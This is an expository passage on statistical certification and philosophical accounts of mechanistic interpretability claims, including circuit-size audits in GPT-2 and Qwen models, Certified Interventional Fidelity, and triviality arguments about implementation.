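If D* is zero, no number of trials can support the claim, because a mechanism that falsifies it produces the same results, or results arbitrarily close to them. He et al. built two small networks to show this. In the recurrent network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three, with accuracies of 78%, 80%, 83% and 85%. In the other network, a chain, the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it with about 69.7% accuracy.

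The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. By then, the recurrent network has combined unit 1's starting value three times and every other unit's starting value twice. Values that enter a parity an even number of times cancel, so without errors the output would equal the input. With errors, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which also happens 57.8% of the time.

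The two networks therefore give the same distribution of outputs for every starting state, so experiments at this delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. But they differ in integrated information, which is zero if some way of cutting connections between a system's parts makes no difference to its behaviour. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain.

The match holds only for a delay of two updates. After one or three updates the outputs have different distributions, so an experimenter who can choose the delay can separate the networks without looking inside. Recording a single interior unit also separates them, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. More generally, He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network behaves identically at that delay. One can build it by giving each time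 step its own layer.

Internal recordings can also fail to distinguish different mechanisms. In a parity network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' fidelities, where fidelity is 1 for a unit that makes no errors and 0 for one that performs at chance. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give exactly the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long one records. Setting one of the unrecorded units from outside, even once, removes the ambiguity.

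### The price of a circuit claim

For trained networks, He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set whose swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. They calculated it exactly for the 30 small parity networks by testing every set of hidden units on all 512 combinations of a starting string, a string to swap from and a continuation. Circuit size can change during training. At a threshold of 90%, it fell from four units to three between two checkpoints of one network, though accuracy was 100% at both.

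The table shows the results for the five GPT-2 models that differ only in random seed. The last column gives the median number of swaps needed to certify at α = 0.05 that two heads suffice at the 90% threshold.

| Seed | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% | Swaps to certify two heads at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
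| 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |
| 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |

The claim is true of all five models, but certifying it takes 186 times as many swaps for the last model as for the first. For seed 81, the best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and in the nearest false mechanism it would succeed exactly 90% of the time. This gives a D* of about 0.043 nats and a lower bound of about 70 swaps. For seed 343, the two rates are 90.5% and 90%, and the bound rises to about 20,000 swaps. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the rates makes the number of swaps needed about four times as large.

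OpenAI's own GPT-2 small needs three heads at the 90% threshold, and its best pair succeeds only 46.6% of the time. He and colleagues also followed one of the seed models through the second half of its training. At the 95% threshold, the model's circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

Researchers often test every candidate circuit on a fixed batch of prompts instead of using a certificate. With many candidates, one is likely to exceed the threshold by luck. He et al. set thresholds half a percentage point above the best candidate's true success rate, so any claim that a candidate met the threshold was false. Testing on a fixed batch still led to this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificate produced no such false claims in 3,600 audits.

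### Why "no fewer" costs more than "at most"

Finding one set of k heads that works is enough to show that at most k heads suffice, and the information distance is that of the best set. To show that no smaller set suffices, every smaller set must be ruled out, and the minimum amounts of experimentation needed to do so add up.

For example, suppose four candidate sets succeed 75%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, and we want to certify that none of them reaches 90%. With α at 0.05, the bound is about 32 trials for the first set, 10 for the second, 4 for the third and 2 for the fourth, or 48 in total. A fifth set would add to this total, but it would not raise the bound for the claim that some set succeeds more than 50% of the time, because that bound depends only on the best set.

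In He and colleagues' results for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 100 swaps were enough to certify that three heads suffice at 90% on a task of recalling a country's capital. Certifying that no single head suffices took 800 swaps, and certifying that no pair does took 114,148.

The model has 336 heads and therefore 56,280 pairs, so the last figure is only about two swaps per pair. Most pairs have little effect and can be dismissed after two failures, because a pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row with a probability of at most 1%. Having so many pairs doesn't require a stricter standard for each. If the claim is false, at least one pair reaches 90%, and the researcher can assert the claim only by wrongly dismissing that pair.

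A claim that some set works requires a correction for the number of candidates, because any of them could succeed by luck. In the larger models, there are up to 10²⁶ sets of the relevant sizes. If all had equal weight, the evidence for the successful one would have to be up to 10²⁶ times as strong as it would be without a correction. He and colleagues instead run a search first and give the jth candidate it proposes a weight of 1/(j(j + 1)). If the third candidate works, its evidence has to be only about 12 times as strong. The swaps used to test candidates after the search must be new, so that luck in the search doesn't count as evidence.

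### Audits with a predicted cost

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, a search proposed sets of heads and a pilot estimated how often they would succeed. Before the main experiment, the researchers wrote down the claims, the candidate sets and a predicted range for the number of swaps. They then tested each claim on new prompts.

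They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. The other three ended without a certificate, which doesn't show that they are false. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of swaps fell within the predicted range, which was meant to cover 80% of outcomes. The 5% error limit applies to each certificate separately, so the chance that at least one of the 220 is wrong could be higher. But in a separate sample of at least 5,000 prompt pairs per claim, every certified set again exceeded its threshold.

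The researchers also certified all 118 claims that no smaller set suffices. In six of the 16 combinations, the upper and lower bounds met, giving an exact circuit size at 90%. Using the same procedure, they certified in five models that a safety behaviour, refusing harmful requests, depends on a single direction in the model's activations.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) deals with a simpler kind of claim. It estimates the average score of an already proposed explanation over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. The score could be the share of swaps in which a network and a simplified version of it give the same answer.

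If the number of tests is fixed in advance, about 738 tests, or log(40)/(2 × 0.05²), are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when these seem good enough. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. CIF instead uses confidence sequences, series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, no matter when the researcher stops.

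CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that they weight the results. If one type of swap makes up 10% of the stated distribution but a researcher samples it 30% of the time, each of those results gets a weight of one third. The weighted estimate still applies to the original claim, but targeted sampling doesn't always reduce the number of runs. In one of Asiaee's tests, it took 131 runs to certify a claim that ordinary sampling certified in 64.

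That test used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified it by keeping the 256 most variable of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the original and simplified networks agreed in an estimated 99% of cases, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement above 90%. A cruder confidence sequence, which does not account for how little the scores vary, needed 1,141 runs. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the estimated agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks in the main comparison could be certified at 90%.

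Asiaee also evaluated five circuits in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 attention heads, on indirect-object identification. The score measured how much of the model's lost preference for the right name returned when the circuit's activations were restored. Average scores ranged from 95.9% to 97.2%, and Asiaee used CIF to certify that all five circuits recover at least 95%. Both the 3-head and 13-head circuits passed, so certifying one circuit doesn't rule out another.

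The guarantee covers the average of the chosen score, for the chosen inputs and interventions. Asiaee emphasises that it doesn't show the explanation captures the right causal structure. With the unrestricted map from the previous section, compare-and-pick predicts every swap in the maximum network, so CIF would certify it at any threshold below 100%, and testing more swaps would only strengthen the certificate. An average can also hide a consistent failure, since an explanation certified at 99% might be wrong for every input of a type that makes up less than 1% of the distribution.

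### Same algorithm, different circuit sizes

The methods can give different verdicts on the same networks without contradicting each other, because they compare different things.

| Method | Causal level | Resolution | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruity | Activations of all layers taken together | How well linear maps translate between the activations | Changes to components that don't matter for the task |
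| Circuit size | Sets of hidden units or attention heads | Whether the answer changes as predicted in more than a set share of swaps | Swaps of those components between inputs |
| CIF | Whatever the proposed explanation uses | The average of a chosen score | A stated distribution of swaps or other changes |

Even two reasonable scores can give very different results for the same experiment. Suppose a model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and −4 on an altered prompt, and restoring some heads raises it from −4 to −0.4 every time. Asiaee's recovery score is 45%. The success rate is zero on a test that counts only changed answers, like He and colleagues', because the model still prefers the wrong name.

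Congruity could therefore show that two models share an algorithm even if their circuits differ in size. Sun and Toneva mention earlier findings that larger models use more components for indirect-object identification but the same algorithm. For recalling capitals, He and colleagues' audits found no steady trend in the number of heads as models grow. At the 90% threshold, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each need exactly three. The middle model might use a different algorithm, or it might run the same one with fewer heads. The number of heads doesn't settle which, and He and colleagues didn't compare the models' activations.

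Equal circuit size doesn't prove that two models have the same mechanism either. In four of the five seed models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. In the fifth, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. This suggests that the pairs have similar roles, but the swaps don't show what information the heads carry.

For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The swaps by He and colleagues use a second prompt that differs only in the repeated name, so it ends with "Mary gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "John". The swap makes the model answer "John" whether the heads carry the name itself or the position of the answer, because John is the second name in both prompts.

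To separate the two possibilities, we could take the heads' outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and insert them into the model's run on the original prompt. The answer is "John" again, but now it is the first name. Heads that carry the name would make the model answer "John" on the original prompt, while heads that carry the position would make it answer "Mary". Two models could get different results on this test even if both their circuits consist of two heads.

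## What should a claim that a model implements a mechanism specify?

Two researchers can agree that two attention heads carry the answer but expect different results from the next activation swap, because the claim doesn't specify whether the heads carry a name or a position. Philosophers of mind have long asked how much a claim about implementation has to specify. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. If he was right, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from being told that it implements a particular automaton.

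His target was a simple account of implementation that Curtis-Trudel (2024) sets out in *Computation in Context*. On this account, a physical system implements a machine if we can map the system's states to the machine's so that the physical transitions mirror the machine's. A rock warming in the sun passes this test for parity machine A, whose running bit p starts at 0 and takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1 on the input 1, 0, 1, 1.

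| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the rock | 20.0° | 20.1° | 20.2° | 20.3° | 20.4° |
| Value of p that we assign to it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each temperature occurs only once, so the assignments never conflict, and we could have matched the rock to any other sequence of five states just as easily. John Searle made the related point that the same physical states can be read as symbols in incompatible ways. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a recent version in which a single sequence of voltages can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock prices.

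Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's argument fails because the mapping must also hold for states and inputs that don't occur. For example, if the second bit had been 1, A would have stored 0 at moment 2. The rock receives no bits, and nothing about it determines which temperature would have followed a different one. Chalmers also required a separate part of the system for each component of the machine's state. He concluded that these conditions place very strong constraints on any system that implements a given automaton.

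In the rejoinder *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements an automaton's trace, meaning the states the automaton goes through in one run. The rock does go through A's trace. But a claim about a mechanism also covers other runs, since an interchange intervention tests what would happen if the stored bit were different.

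Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they don't settle which algorithm a neural network implements. Sutter and colleagues prove that every algorithm for a task fits every suitable network that solves it, even under interventions, if the maps between network and algorithm are unrestricted.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard that theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Their own account starts from a necessary condition they call "No Computation without Abstraction". A system implements an algorithm only if we can translate the system's variables into new ones with an invertible map, then group the new variables and summarise each group as one variable of the algorithm. Interventions on the algorithm must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions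 on the system.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is the hierarchical equality task. An algorithm for it has three binary variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two items are the same, B₂ is 1 if the last two are the same, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. They build a small network by hand whose first layer contains max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), the same kind of pair as in the maximum network. Both units are 0 when the first two items match, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so the pair serves as B₁ without any translation.

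The variables can be harder to find in a trained network. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers could not find groups of units that played the roles of B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on this task, but they found both variables after rotating a layer's activation space. An account of implementation that banned all translations, including this rotation, would therefore exclude a network that seems to have learned the algorithm.

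But if we allow every invertible translation, we also admit circuits such as one that first computes D₁, whether the first two items are the same. It then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four items and outputs it. No variable in this circuit records whether the last two items match, but we can define one that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and it always equals B₂. This translation is invertible, so the circuit meets the condition.

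The interventions show how artificial the match is. On the items 1, 1, 1, 0, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is 0. Setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm changes the answer to 1, but setting D₁ to 0 in the circuit doesn't change the output, which depends only on D₂. To get the predicted effect, we also have to replace the rule for D₂ with "the last two items differ".

Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to treat their condition as sufficient as well as necessary. They adopt the view that we can learn from a good causal explanation what would happen if things were different and how to control the outcome, and even the artificial match provides both. For the same reason, they see a positive side to the triviality theorem, whose proof describes how to control a network through an algorithm that people understand. But in practice, the required interventions may be too complicated to find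 or carry out.

They also take seriously the intuition that the circuit with D₁ and D₂ doesn't really implement the algorithm, and trace it to a further goal, prediction. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child uses the three-variable algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, because only the items have changed. If the child fails, we conclude that the first test didn't measure what we thought it did. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. Researchers who located causal variables using only linear maps could better predict how well a model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira.

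The choice of admissible maps therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. If we want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand. If we want to predict behaviour on new inputs, the map has to pick out variables that the system uses to process those inputs. They think this requirement may justify focusing on linear maps, and they knew of no pretrained language model with a causal variable in a non-linear code. But small recurrent networks do have such codes, and the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

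This gives researchers a test, but not a rule for deciding in advance which maps to allow. They can fit a map on shapes and faces, freeze it, and apply it to arrows. Success on new inputs isn't enough, because the artificial map for compare-and-pick also works for every pair of positive whole numbers. A more demanding test uses the network's mistakes. Geiger and colleagues hold that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If a frozen map reads "same" from a network given two different arrows, the network's answer should be wrong in the corresponding way. A map that computes the correct value from the inputs would never predict these errors.

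### Does the system choose the description?

Philosophers disagree about whether any description of a system is privileged. Curtis-Trudel argues that even if every system implements every computation under some description, computational claims needn't be trivial. They are relative to a description that the context makes salient, and given that description they can be as substantial as anyone could reasonably want. Once we specify which physical quantity counts as p and what counts as an input bit, it is a factual question whether a rock tracks parity, and the answer is no.

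Ma and Kanai defend the opposing view, that a system has a computational structure in virtue of its own dynamics. They need this because they are asking whether consciousness could depend on computation, and it would be odd if someone's consciousness depended on how an observer labels their brain. They separate three choices that researchers make: names for the states; the system's boundary, variables and interventions; and a grain, which is close to what resolution means here. The names are arbitrary, but Ma and Kanai argue that the dynamics determine the grain once researchers have chosen the boundary, variables and interventions.

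Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, turn this into a definition. Two states s and s′ of a system are equivalent if

Tr(s, a, w, J) = Tr(s′, a, w, J)

for every admissible intervention a, every admissible sequence of later inputs w and every admissible readout J. A readout is a set of variables that someone records together, and Tr is the series of values they record from then on. Two whole systems match if one-to-one translations between their states, inputs, interventions and readouts preserve all these results. If the only readout is the output and nobody intervenes except by choosing inputs, the definition reduces to state minimisation, which can't distinguish parity machines A, B, C and D.

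Internal interventions and readouts can distinguish systems that produce the same outputs. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the XOR of the input and the old value of x. One version keeps the bits in two registers and overwrites them at each step. An unfolded version uses a new pair of units for every step, and its outputs match the first version's up to a chosen length. Holding y at 1 throughout a run requires fixing one register in the first version but a different unit at every step in the unfolded one. Kanai and Ma conclude that the systems don't match, because no single unit in the unfolded version corresponds to the register.

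That conclusion depends on which interventions are admissible. If fixing all the y units together counts as one intervention, the register does have a counterpart. Kanai and Ma say that admissible interventions and readouts must belong to the system's own physical organisation, so that an observer can't invent them. Machine B, which stores its whole input string, is a good test of whether this requirement is enough.

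B is in different physical states after the strings 1 and 10. If we may only read its output and replace the whole string, the two states are equivalent, and B has two states overall, like A. If we may also read every stored bit, the two states are different, and B has a separate state for every string. Each stored bit is a real part of the machine and helps produce its output, so the physical organisation permits the finer description, but it doesn't exclude the coarser one. Kanai and Ma require that a group of states and an intervention together determine the next group. Grouping B's strings by parity meets this requirement when interventions replace whole strings, but not when they change single bits. Single-bit interventions also stop A from being a causal abstraction of B.

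Deciding what counts as "admissible" therefore requires the same choice again. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that a system can have several intrinsic groupings at different grains, and they leave open which one matters. Ma and Kanai say that the independence they defend holds only for a given choice of boundary, variables and interventions, and they don't claim that the system makes this choice.

Their best defence is that such choices can be wrong in a way that names cannot. Renaming p changes no prediction, but treating B's second stored bit as its running parity leads to predictions of effects that don't occur. This is a good reply to the example of the rock, but it doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions of B, because each correctly predicts the results of the experiments it allows. Researchers comparing two networks only need to state which description they are using, although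 a theory of consciousness may need one privileged description. Curtis-Trudel and Ma and Kanai agree that once the description is stated, the networks determine the verdict.

### From effects to organisation

Joshi and colleagues ask the same of interpretability researchers, using terms from causal inference. They ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the class of interventions needed to measure it. They also ask for the equivalence class, meaning all the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and the conditions under which the result should transfer to other cases.

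Suppose swapping the outputs of some heads makes a model prefer "John" to "Mary". The estimand is the average change in this preference over a set of prompts, and the experiment shows that changing these heads is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the model needs these heads or that no other heads would do, both of which are implied by calling them "the mechanism". Joshi and colleagues read 50 papers and compared 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or a phrase such as "the circuit". This pilot study assigned each verb a usual causal meaning, so its results are evidence of ambiguous wording, not of false findings.

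How much ambiguity is acceptable in a claim depends on what the claim is used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that for sorting activations into two classes, it doesn't matter if an invertible linear map has mixed the underlying features. Steering a model may require only the right subspace. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual feature, because the edit would otherwise change its neighbours too.

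A mechanism includes how its components affect one another, so a list of the components that affect the output does not fully describe it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore distinguish a component's relevance from its role, and the roles from their organisation. They illustrate organisation with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neural activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single side could have revealed.

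Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later components make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. If removing a head has little effect, the head may therefore be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for it.

Researchers can combine interventions to find out how components depend on each other. Suppose they think head F influences the answer only through head G. They swap F's output and see the answer change, then repeat the swap while holding G's output at its original value. If the answer no longer changes, F worked through G on that prompt. If it still changes, F also has another route to the output. A claim that only lists F and G doesn't imply either result.

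### What to state

These proposals and the earlier examples suggest that a claim of implementation should state

- the causal level, including which variables affect which others
- the resolution, or which values of each variable count as different
- the alignment map, and the family of maps that the researchers searched
- the distribution of inputs
- the intervention set, and how interventions on the algorithm translate into interventions on the network
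- the error, including the score, the threshold and the number of tests
- any rival mechanisms that would have given the same results
- the conditions under which the claim should hold for other inputs or models.

### The indirect-object circuit, restated

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explain indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, which they found mainly through causal interventions. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", one class, the S-inhibition heads, suppresses the repeated name, John, and another, the name-mover heads, produces the other name, Mary.

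People often shorten the result to "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object with this circuit". For these two classes, a testable version could read as follows.

In GPT-2 small, on prompts from a stated set of templates and names, the S-inhibition heads' outputs at the last word represent the repeated name, and the name-mover heads' outputs there represent the other name. The S-inhibition heads affect the answer through the name-mover heads. If we replace the outputs of either class of heads with its outputs on a prompt with the same two names but the other one repeated, the model prefers the name this algorithm predicts in at least 90% of cases.

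The 90% threshold is only an example. A full version would include similar statements about the other five classes. The original evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others.

| Part of the claim | Restated version | What the original evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Classes of attention heads and the dependencies between them | The selection of 26 heads and their division into seven classes |
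| Resolution | Which of two names the model prefers | The overall behaviour, but not an account of every single answer |
| Alignment map | One class for the repeated name, another for the remaining name | The roles of the classes, but not a tested map from every activation to a value |
| Input distribution | Stated templates and names | Prompts of the kind in the study, but not other wordings or longer stories |
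| Intervention set | Swaps of one class at a time | The interventions in the study, while any others need their own tests |
| Error | At least 90% of swaps | Three quantitative criteria, but not this threshold |
| Rivals | Other circuits and other readings of the same heads | No claim that this is the only circuit |

The three criteria are faithfulness (the circuit reproduces the behaviour), completeness (it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing else). Wang and colleagues report that the criteria support their explanation but also point to remaining gaps, which the short version of the claim omits.

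The row on resolution matters because GPT-2 small often gets the task wrong. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, so an algorithm that always names the right person mispredicts the model's answer on about one prompt in five. A claim could cover only the prompts that the model answers correctly, or only the model's average preference for the right name. It could also explain the errors, for example by predicting that the S-inhibition heads carry the wrong name when the model fails.

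Stating the alignment map requires deciding whether the S-inhibition outputs carry a name or a position. Suppose we take these outputs from "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" and insert them into the prompt about John and Mary. If they carry the name, the model will suppress "Tom", which doesn't help it choose between John and Mary. If they carry the position, the model will suppress the name that comes first and still answer "Mary". The restated claim excludes this case because it allows only swaps between prompts with the same two people. A stronger claim would include it and specify which result to expect.

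Joshi and colleagues warn that rival circuits can produce the same behaviour, citing Wang and colleagues' paper. The three heads that He and colleagues needed in GPT-2 small don't conflict with Wang and colleagues' 26, because swapping the three only had to change the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the whole path from the names to the answer.

### Carrying the explanation to another model

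Attention head numbers don't correspond between models, so only the algorithm, the roles and the dependencies between them could transfer. Hu and colleagues cite findings that circuit-level algorithms stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carry them out. They recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same as conditions change, and changing the level of the explanation if the stable parts are at a different level.

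For a Pythia model, researchers would keep the algorithm, the prompts, the family of maps and the 90% threshold from the restated claim. They would use some of the prompts to look for heads that play the two roles, then fix that choice and run the swaps on the remaining prompts, with new names. They would repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model to check whether the search alone can produce a good score. Finally, they would swap the S-inhibition heads while holding the name-mover heads at their original values, which should leave the answer unchanged. A different number of heads in each class wouldn't count against the match, because the claim doesn't specify a number.

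If the Pythia model passes, the restated claim holds for it too, within the stated error. This would justify using the algorithm to predict the model's answers to similar prompts, but not deleting the heads outside the two classes, since the claim doesn't cover that intervention. If the model passes the swap tests but fails the final check, only the roles transfer to it, not the organisation.

To apply an explanation to a model they haven't tested, researchers need evidence about the population it comes from, such as all models trained by one recipe with different random seeds. Suppose they test five models drawn at random from that population and the claim holds in all five. If it held in only 55% of the population, this would happen about 5% of the time, so they can be 95% confident only that it holds in at least 55% of such models. To raise that 55% to 95%, they would need 59 successes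 and no failures. Even then, the result wouldn't cover a model trained further on other data, because that model no longer belongs to the population they sampled.
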